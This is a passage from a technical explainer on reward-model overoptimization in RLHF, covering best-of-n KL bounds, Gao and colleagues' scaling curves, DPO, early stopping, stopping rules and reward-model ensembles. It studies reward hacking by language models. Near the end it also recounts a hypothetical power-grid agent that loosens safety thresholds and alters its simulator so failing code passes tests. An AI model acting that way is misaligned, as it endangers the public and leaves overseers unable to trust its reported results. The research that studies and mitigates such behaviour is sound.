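They optimized the proxy reward with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55.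 Results for single prompts are erratic in this way, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

### How far best-of-n moves from the reference policy

Best-of-n involves no training, but it still produces a new distribution over responses, and that distribution has a KL divergence from the reference policy. Rank all responses by proxy score, and let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than a given one. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, it has density n·u^(n−1). The log ratio of new to old probability is therefore log n + (n − 1)·log u. Under the new distribution log u averages −1/n, which gives

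KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000 it is 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10.0 nats. Taking sixty times as many samples adds only about 4 nats.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although researchers had long treated it as exact. The derivation assumes that the n samples are all different. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The overstatement is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For long answers δ is usually tiny and the formula is accurate, but it may be far too high for a riddle with a two-word answer at n = 60,000.

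### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues write the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. They find that one curve fits best-of-n and another fits reinforcement learning. Each curve has two positive coefficients, α and b, whose values depend on the method and the proxy, and it peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
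| Gold reward | d(α − b·d) | d(α − b·log d) |
| Slope | α − 2b·d | α − b − b·log d |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2b) | e^(α/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4b) | b·e^(α/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/b | e^(α/b) |

With best-of-n, the whole gain disappears at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL at the peak. With reinforcement learning, it disappears at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL, so a developer who overshoots the peak by a given factor loses a smaller share of the gain than with best-of-n.

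Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it at n = 60,000. They are less confident in the reinforcement learning curve near the starting point, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. They chose both curves because the curves fit the data, and did not derive either from a theory of reward errors.

They do suggest what the coefficients mean. The term α·d grows in proportion to the square root of the KL, as does the gain for normally distributed scores. Ordinary noise in the proxy lowers α but cannot make the curve turn down. They prove a version of this for a proxy equal to the true score plus independent normal noise, where the expected true score always rises with the proxy. They therefore attribute b mainly to failures outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may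 always be better in that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In economic terms, a low α resembles effort wasted on padding, while b reflects errors like the exploit in the three-answer example, which make stronger optimization harmful.

### Distances under different methods

PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this with human judges, who rated the two methods' summaries as similar in quality at equal average proxy reward, even though the PPO policy was further from its starting point. By the formula, best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to move as far as their policy at 250 nats.

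The reason is that a policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward, and each of them adds to the KL. Best-of-n makes no such changes, apart from side effects of selecting on the score. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They conclude that KL is useful for tracking optimization within one method but not for comparing it across methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold and reached a higher peak gold reward.

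A KL budget is therefore hard to carry over from one training method to another. An employer can carry over a bonus scheme more easily, since 5 percent of sales means the same thing in every shop.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

In best-of-n, α and b both changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but in reinforcement learning α was nearly constant and only b fell as the reward model grew. Because b appears in an exponent, small reductions in it have a large effect. If α = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, at a KL of 7.4 nats. If b is 0.4 instead, it peaks at 1.79, at 20 nats. Cutting b by a fifth therefore nearly triples the KL at the peak and raises the peak gold reward by about a third.

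More comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

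The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected, given that a more capable policy might find a reward model's flaws sooner, as a clever salesperson finds the loopholes in a commission plan. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher level. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

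Developers can also replace the reward model during training, as a school might write a new test each year. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps and trains a new reward model before each, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a gain of d(α − b·log d + b·log k). The largest possible gain and the total distance at which it occurs are then both k times as large as with one reward model. This assumes that α and b stay the same in every step and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the pattern to break down when the steps become very short.

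### What the KL penalty added

In most of their reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty, and the divergence grew as training went on. In a separate experiment, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several values of β. The penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but not a measurably higher gold reward. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping training early would have.

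The gain in proxy reward agrees with the theory, because the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference. The experiment shows that the extra proxy reward was entirely reward error. In the workplace version, one group of employees would get a small bonus and another a large one, and the employer would stop the large-bonus group from changing further once its habits had changed as much as the other group's. The small-bonus group would report better figures, but the real output of the two groups would be equal.

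The penalized policies had no more gold reward than unpenalized ones at the same distance. This counts against comparing the penalty to a weak incentive that improves the mix of behaviour, the way a small bonus can keep employees from neglecting unmeasured tasks. The penalty helped by limiting how far the policy moved, so it is more like a rule that restricts what employees may do than a lower rate of pay.

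The evidence is narrow, however. Gao and colleagues used mostly default settings for PPO, with one policy size and one reward model size, and they warn that this result in particular could be sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Even the "unpenalized" runs were restrained, because PPO limits how far each update may move the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit slows the growth of the KL even when β is zero, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

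*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes more broadly that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL, and that such stopping is itself an implicit form of KL regularization. Later experiments suggest that other restraints can do better. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), runs with various KL coefficients kept improving in gold reward only while they stayed close to the initial policy. A method that kept the policy to responses like those the reward model was trained on avoided overoptimization at larger distances. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* penalizes the size of the training gradient, on the theory that exploits are often narrow peaks in the score. Policies trained this way won more comparisons judged by a GPT model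 than policies trained with a KL penalty. How much true utility a policy can gain at a given distance from the initial policy thus depends partly on the restraint, and the KL penalty is weak in that it treats safe and unsafe directions alike.

### The same decline without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can over-optimize even though it trains no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and asked GPT-4 whether each summary was better than a human-written one. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. Runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked a quarter of the way through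 the first pass over the data.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which they had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The rise and fall in win rates is therefore better established than the curve's exact shape.

DPO leaves much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. Any policy that gives these two responses equal probability, however small, then minimizes the DPO loss. A policy that gives each of them probability one half therefore fits the data no better than one that puts nearly all its probability on the third response, which appears in neither comparison. In small-scale experiments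 by Rafailov and colleagues, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

Size had a clearer effect here than in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was the least prone to it. This makes sense because the policy in DPO also serves as the reward model, so a larger network is both a better measure and a more capable agent.

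### How much optimization the data can support

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias study how the KL budget K should depend on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They find that the achievable gain grows in proportion to √min(log M, K).

In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and any given response suits a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no policy can gain more than

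σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the limit for normal scores with a perfect proxy. The part with M comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and choosing any other response gains nothing on average because the data contain no information about it. About 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt. The largest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by roughly σ·√(2·log N), so even a policy that always found the best of these 2pM responses would gain only about σ·√(2·log(2pM)).

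Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which takes about M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy draws a random group of about e^K suitable responses and picks the highest-ranked, a form of best-of-n. The policy's gain has the same form, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM), and for large budgets the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. The same growth rate holds when the labels are noisy.

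More data therefore raises the limit on the gain slowly. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the gain is at most 3.90 with 100,000 comparisons and 4.45 with a million. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let the budget K grow in line with log(pM), adding about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. Because developers do not know p, they can use this advice to decide how fast to raise K, but not what value to start from.

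The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the tests found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A line in log M explained 99.0 percent, too close to √log M to tell which form is right. √log M fitted better for the larger proxies, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The results strongly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth of the peak gold reward with M.

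The advice about K has much less support, because they fitted the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurred. The theory does not predict a peak either. The proxy in their proof is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so any gain in its average score is an equal gain in average true reward. Optimizing beyond log(pM) would then be useless but harmless. A larger budget is dangerous when the real reward model is less well calibrated than this ideal one.

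### Whether a better measure justifies a stronger incentive

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's single-task formula, the best bonus rises as the measure becomes less noisy. In the experiments on reward-model size, larger reward models have a smaller b and allow more optimization before the peak. This fits the prediction if the KL at the peak is taken as the strength of the incentive. To apply the rule, however, a developer needs to know which of two reward models is better before training a policy on either. The obvious test is accuracy on held-out comparisons.

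Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show that this test can mislead. They trained policies to write stories, with rewards based on the verdicts of a judge, a language model that reads two stories and picks the better one. Some judges gave a verdict at once, and others wrote out their reasoning first. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than direct judges of the same size did, at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with direct judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold standard. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

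The same reversal appeared during the training of a single reasoning judge, where a version with 79.2 percent accuracy trained better policies than a later one with 82.3 percent. Rafailov and colleagues also found almost no relation between comparison accuracy and policy quality in DPO and SLiC. Held-out accuracy is measured on existing responses, but training produces new ones. The reward model in the three-answer example correlated at 0.88 with true utility under the reference policy and still led to a bad result. A better measure justifies a stronger incentive only if it stays accurate on the behaviour that the incentive produces.

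Judge size predicted the results more reliably than judge accuracy did. With a policy of 4 billion parameters, results kept improving as direct judges grew to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Raychev and colleagues also varied β from 0.1 down to 0.002 with a direct judge, and the lowest value, which restrained the policy least, gave the highest gold rating. This is consistent with the earlier declines, because even the least restrained policy moved less than about one nat and may never have reached the point where further optimization lowers the gold rating. The result also shows that a developer can lose much of the available gain by setting β too high.

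The gold standard in this experiment is open to question because it was a direct judge from the same family of models. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the outputs of the two kinds of training, it preferred those from the direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. Also, 94 percent of the stories from one policy trained by a direct judge began with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories for one prompt cannot detect such repetition, so variety across stories was an unmeasured task for both the gold standard and the proxy.

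## Early stopping as a limit on optimization

A developer can also restrain a policy by ending training before the policy has moved far from π₀. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping did. In an idealized form of training, the two methods produce exactly the same policy.

### Steps and the KL penalty

Suppose each training step maximizes η·E[U] minus the KL divergence from the current policy, where η is a small step size. By the formula for the tilted policy, the step multiplies every response's probability by exp(η·U(y)), before rescaling. After T steps the multipliers have accumulated:

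π_T(y) = π₀(y)·exp(ηT·U(y)) / Z

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) derives a closed form for this procedure, which mathematicians call mirror descent. The reward strength λ is the number of steps times the step size. Twenty steps of size 0.05 give the optimal policy for β = 1, and ten steps of the same size give the optimal policy for β = 2, even though no step penalizes distance from π₀.

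The formula also predicts how fast the policy drifts. For small λ, the KL divergence is about λ²·Var(U)/2, so doubling the number of steps quadruples it. Gao and colleagues found roughly quadratic growth in PPO runs without a KL penalty.

In other settings the match is only approximate. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) compares gradient descent with very small steps to ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. Stopping at time t results in at most 1.69 times the estimation error of a ridge penalty with weight 1/t.

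A penalty and an early stop also affect the policy differently. Developers usually apply the penalty by subtracting β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the score of each response the policy writes. At β = 0.5, a response that has become ten times as likely loses 1.15 points. The penalty grows until it offsets the response's higher score, so the policy settles even if training continues. Without the penalty, responses keep their full scores throughout training, and only stopping the run limits an exploit. A penalty also pulls the policy back from drift that earned no reward, while an early stop leaves that drift in place.

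Ordinary gradient training takes a different path from mirror descent. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response, and training follows the exact gradient of average proxy reward. Each logit then rises at the rate π(y)·(U(y) − E[U]), so a rare response gains slowly even if its score is high. In the three-answer example, the exploit's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.009 and the good answer's at 0.42. By the time good answers make up 98 percent of responses, the exploit has shrunk from 0.1 percent to about 0.03 percent, and true utility is 1.96. The optimal policy for a fixed β has a true utility of at most 0.79, whatever the value of β. The exploit would still come to dominate if gradient training continued many times longer.

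Early stopping can therefore protect against rare exploits much better than a KL penalty. The advantage may be smaller in real networks, where responses share parameters, so training on common responses can also make a similar but rare exploit more likely. Gao and colleagues found no such advantage in gold reward.

### Why true reward falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the fall in true reward geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* and use the explanation to derive a stopping rule. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving later actions less weight. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these weighted frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

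Each table is a point in a high-dimensional space. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that always take the same action in a given state. A reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy as far as possible in the direction of the proxy reward. The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how well they agree. At 0 degrees, they rank all policies identically. At any angle below 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy also raises the true reward, until the policy reaches a face of the polytope and has to change direction.

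A walk across a flat room works the same way. Suppose the proxy reward increases toward the east, and the true reward increases in a direction 40 degrees north of east. Someone walking east gains 0.77 units of true reward per metre until they meet a slanting wall. They can then gain more proxy reward only by following the wall 60 degrees south of east, and each metre adds 0.5 to the proxy reward but subtracts 0.17 from the true reward.

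The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle. With the proxy reward scaled to length one, the developer stops before the first step that gains less than sin θ of proxy reward per unit of distance. In the room, this threshold is sin 40°, or 0.64, so the walker stops at the wall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some true reward within the angle θ of the proxy would fall during a step if and only if the step's gain per unit of distance is below the threshold. This gain never increases along the path of steepest ascent, so the rule selects the policy on that path with the best worst-case true reward.

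This protection can also forgo gains in true reward, because the rule stops the walker whenever continuing could lower any true reward within the angle. If the wall slanted the other way, the walker would follow it 60 degrees north of east and gain 0.94 units of true reward per metre. The proxy reward would still rise by only 0.5 units per metre, so the rule would stop the walker there too.

### The cost of the stopping rule

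Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated networks of up to 512 states. For each, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at various angles to it. They varied optimization pressure by changing the strength of regularization rather than the number of steps. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Small falls were far more common than large ones, and in a follow-up on random networks the average fall was about 3 percent of the gap between the worst and best policies. Falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to future rewards.

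The rule prevented every fall. It also lost, on average, about 10 percent of true reward in the random networks, 20 percent in the trees, 30 percent in the plain grids and 44 percent in grids with a cliff edge. Where true reward would otherwise have fallen, a line fitted to the results implies that the rule produced a net gain only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the gap between the worst and best policies. Such a rule makes sense where any fall would be very harmful, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend it for that use.

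The angle is also a poor guide for language models, because it gives every response equal weight, no matter how rarely the reference policy produces it. In the three-answer example, proxy reward and true utility have a correlation of 0.88 under π₀, but the angle between them is 153 degrees. A developer who knew that angle would not train at all and would miss the available gains, while one who estimated it from the correlation would get 28 degrees and lose the guarantee.

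### Choosing n in best-of-n

Best-of-n raises the same problem at inference time, when the model answers users. The developer must decide how many responses to sample for each prompt. Let u be a response's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and suppose its true utility is u − u²⁰⁰. True utility then follows the proxy up to about the 97th percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so average true utility is

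n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 200)

This is 0.50 for a single sample, peaks at 0.87 for n = 14 (the whole number nearest √200), and falls to 0.17 at n = 1,000. With an exponent of 20,000, the errors would occupy a region about 100 times smaller, but the best n would be only ten times larger.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this peak the hacking threshold and offers an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find it. The developer scores a sample of responses with both the proxy and a trusted judge, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which the slope of average true reward is zero. The algorithm can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λU). The best λ makes the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile zero, much like the condition for the best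 β in training.

One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with true reward made to fall as proxy reward rose among the top-scoring responses. When only the top 5 percent were affected, a well-chosen λ raised average true reward by about 10 percent over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Another experiment used small reward models trained on labels from a gold model. Where overoptimization occurred, tuning n or λ could prevent it. Where true reward always fell as proxy reward rose, the best choice was to leave the reference policy unchanged.

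If true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, then its average under best-of-n also changes direction at most once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state that this holds for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose a response has a true reward of 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which peaks at 0.61 for n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 45 and is back at 0.63 by n = 1,000. A developer who can't assume that true reward changes direction at most once with the proxy score needs to check a range of values of n and can't rely on finding one point where the slope is zero.

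### What a developer must measure

All these methods need information that the proxy reward does not contain. Human judgements of held-out responses are the most direct source, but detecting a small decline takes many of them. A developer needs about 2,000 independent judgements of each version of the policy to distinguish a 60 percent win rate from a 57 percent one with reasonable confidence.

A second reward model is cheaper, and is more useful the more its errors differ from those of the first. Its scores should stay more accurate than the proxy's if the developer uses them only to choose among, say, twenty saved versions, because the policy is never trained to raise them. *EvalStop* (2026) describes an automatic version that stops a run when the run's scores on separate evaluations show overoptimization. In simulation, 98 percent of its alarms were correct, and it wrongly flagged 1.5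 percent of healthy runs. Stopping every run at a fixed point produced far more false alarms. Nobody has yet reported a test of EvalStop on real training runs.

Developers can also collect fresh labels on the policy's latest responses and train a new reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds, with a gold model in place of human labelers. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once KL exceeded about 200 nats, but by the fourth they stayed positive even at high KL. The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

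Continuing from the latest policy worked much worse. After a second round of overoptimization, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the remaining two rounds. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, using k reward models in turn should multiply the largest possible gain by k, but this assumes that each round stops at its peak. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round, and the new labels did not make up for failing to stop in time.

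Karwowski and colleagues describe a way to combine the two. The developer trains until the stopping rule applies, obtains a more accurate proxy with a smaller θ, and resumes training. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward if the developer can keep improving the proxy until θ approaches zero.

### The comparison with a periodic review

Early stopping resembles paying a full bonus for only a few weeks, before staff have time to learn how to inflate their figures. In the mirror-descent case, this has the same effect as paying a small bonus for long enough that staff settle into new habits. An annual review, in which the employer looks at recent behaviour and corrects the measure, is a fair comparison for fresh labels between rounds. It fits early stopping less well, because employees keep responding to the bonus after the review, while a policy stops changing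 when training ends.

If the review comes too late, a developer can also discard the overtrained policy and restore a saved one, as Wolf and colleagues did by restarting from the original. But an employer who changes the bonus plan can't make staff forget what they learned about gaming the old one.

### Limits on more capable systems

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that such limits become essential as systems grow more capable. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In their model, an agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward. A policy chosen without knowledge of the environment is usually harmless because it cannot accomplish much. A capable agent with an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants.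 Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average true reward is below a threshold s, set between the average true rewards in these two cases.

Their main theorem concerns how much the proxy must reveal about the true reward if the agent is to stay above this threshold:

information ≥ D(s‖e) / p

Here e is the average true reward from maximizing the best arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. D(s‖e) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and e, and p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. If s = 0.5 and e = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply about 4 billion bits. A human comparison provides at most one bit, so comparisons alone could not realistically supply that much.

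The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. This assumption is false, which is why reward models are useful. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal rewards and replaces p with the probability of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this probability may be just as small, but they assume that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. A broad group such as "the power grid keeps running" contains very many detailed histories, and a capable agent could almost always bring about one of them, even if it could rarely produce a particular one. If the probability of reaching the group is near 1, the bound in the example falls to about 4 bits. The theorem shows how a catastrophe could follow from a limited objective, but not that real objectives contain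 too little information.

A third result, called Goldilocks' Law, supports limiting capability. If the agent has several equally good default policies whose true values can differ, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ make a KL-regularized agent do better than the best uninformed policy. The proof uses a proxy equal to a faint copy of the true reward plus independent noise, and shows that average true reward rises as λ increases from zero. The proof does not cover a developer's actual proxy if its errors are not independent, and it gives no way to calculate the best λ.

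Marklund and colleagues treat KL penalties and early stopping as ways to limit what the agent learns about its environment. This description fits a randomly initialized network better than a language model, whose reference policy has already learned much from its training text. Staying close to the reference policy limits new behaviour but does not remove that knowledge. Marklund and colleagues also note that limiting capability reduces the value a system can produce, and they suggest continually updating the objective from human feedback.

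Developers can find the limit by experiment when overshooting it is harmless. If a summarizer trains for too long and writes bad summaries, the developer can go back to an earlier version. Marklund and colleagues describe a case where overshooting would be dangerous. An AI agent maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages for a while but risks a catastrophic blackout. The developer would have to find the limit in simulation, but the agent also alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests.

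## Reward-model ensembles that discount uncertain rewards

A KL penalty or early stopping restrains a policy everywhere, even where the reward model is right. An ensemble is more selective: the developer trains several reward models for the same task, scores each response with all of them, and lowers the reward where the scores disagree. If the scores disagree, at least one is wrong, and the developer can measure the disagreement without knowing the true utility.

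### Building an ensemble and combining its scores

The members of an ensemble need to differ, or they will all make the same mistakes. The cheapest way to vary them is to repeat the training with another random seed, which changes the order of the data and the starting values of the final scoring layer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built ensembles of five in this way. Developers can also give each member a different part of the data. The most expensive method is to pretrain a separate language model for each member, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did in *Helping or Herding?*

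Several scoring layers can share one network to save computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three such layers on a single model and got less overoptimization than with an ordinary reward model. However, a shared network may considerably limit how much the ensemble members differ, according to *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024).

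The members' scores must also be comparable. The Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one member can score every response to a prompt three points lower than another and still predict the same preferences. Its score would then always be the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

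Developers usually combine the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus c times the variance, where c sets the penalty for disagreement. The table applies these rules to an ensemble of three models, with c = 0.1.

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 4 | 4.64 |
| Exploit | 9, 1, 2 | 4.00 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Exploit with a larger error | 12, 1, 2 | 5.00 | 1 | 2.53 |
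| Exploit that fools every member | 9, 9, 8 | 8.67 | 8 | 8.64 |

A policy trained on the first member alone would learn the exploit, which that member scores at 9, over the good answer, which it scores at 5. All three rules score the good answer higher. If the first member gives the exploit 12 points, the mean favors the exploit, and only the other two rules still favor the good answer. No rule helps when every member makes the same mistake. Under the minimum, a single member that wrongly gives a good response a low score can also cause it to be rejected.

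### Why selection favours overestimated responses

Even if a reward model's errors average zero overall, they are positive on average among the responses it scores highest, because a response usually reaches the top partly by being good and partly by being overrated. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this with best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts. For a single random summary, the ranking model and the other reward models gave the same average score, 0.67. When the ranking model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different seeds gave those choices 2.63, and models with a different pretraining gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore error specific to the ranking model and its pretraining. Comparing it only with models that shared its pretraining would have revealed about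 half of that error.

The problem is worse when some responses are harder to score than others. Suppose two groups of responses have the same distribution of true utility. The reward model scores one group exactly, while its errors on the other are normal, independent of true utility, and have mean zero and variance s². Training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), where U is the reward model's score. On average, the errors therefore multiply the odds of the uncertain group by exp(s²/(2β²)), although its responses are no better. With s² = 4, this factor is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.5. If the uncertain responses are worse on average, as strange or off-topic ones tend to be, making them more likely lowers true utility.

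Subtracting s²/(2β) from every score in the uncertain group cancels the factor exactly. Within the group, the policy still favours responses whose errors raised their scores, but these responses are no worse than the rest. True utility is therefore the same as if the policy had been trained on V itself at the same β. If the developer averages k members with independent errors, the error variance of the mean is s²/k, so the necessary deduction falls to s²/(2kβ).

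Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, reach a deduction of the same form by another route. They imagine an adversary who lowers a response's reward by changing its probability distribution, at a cost of β for each nat of divergence from the distribution that the ensemble suggests. The worst case is

−β·log( average of exp(−U_i/β) )

where U_i is the score from member i. For a very large β this equals the mean, and as β approaches zero it becomes the minimum. For normally distributed scores it is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The three rules are thus degrees of caution within one formula. At β = 1, the formula gives the first exploit in the table 1.79 and the good answer 4.55. The version for normal scores would give the exploit −2.33, which is lower than any member's score, because 9, 1 and 2 look nothing like a normal sample.

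Hahami and colleagues also show that the variance term can be added to the reward instead of subtracted. This happens when exp(U/β) is treated as a likelihood, as in the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, and averaged over uncertainty. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify subtracting the term. The reason to subtract it is that training selects for outputs whose rewards are overestimated.

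In practice the deduction is rough, because with five ensemble members the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent. A strongly optimized policy can exploit this error too, by moving toward responses to which the members happen to give similar rewards.

### Ensembles that differ only by seed

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a gold reward model in place of human raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In one version of the data, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

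In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples and 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 percent over the average single reward model, and by about 75 percent when some labels were flipped. No overoptimization occurred when the policy used the ensemble's minimum reward or its mean reward minus a variance penalty, but it did occur with the mean alone when labels were flipped.

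In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and eliminated it when combined with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, and a penalty that large removed much of its gain. By this measure, the ensemble made it safe to give the reward twenty times as much weight relative to the penalty.

The variance between members shows why the rules differ. With flipped labels, it grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, as the policy found responses that some members overrated. It grew by only about 20 percent when 0.1 times the variance was deducted from the mean. Most reasonable values of c worked well, and using more than four or five members helped little. These results do not support the exact coefficient that Hahami and colleagues recommend, 1/(2β), which would be 50 at β = 0.01.

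The experiment favors ensembles, however, because randomly flipped labels contain no consistent wrong rule to learn, so much of the damage differs from one member to the next. But when human raters lean toward long or confident answers, every member learns the same bias.

### Errors that the members share

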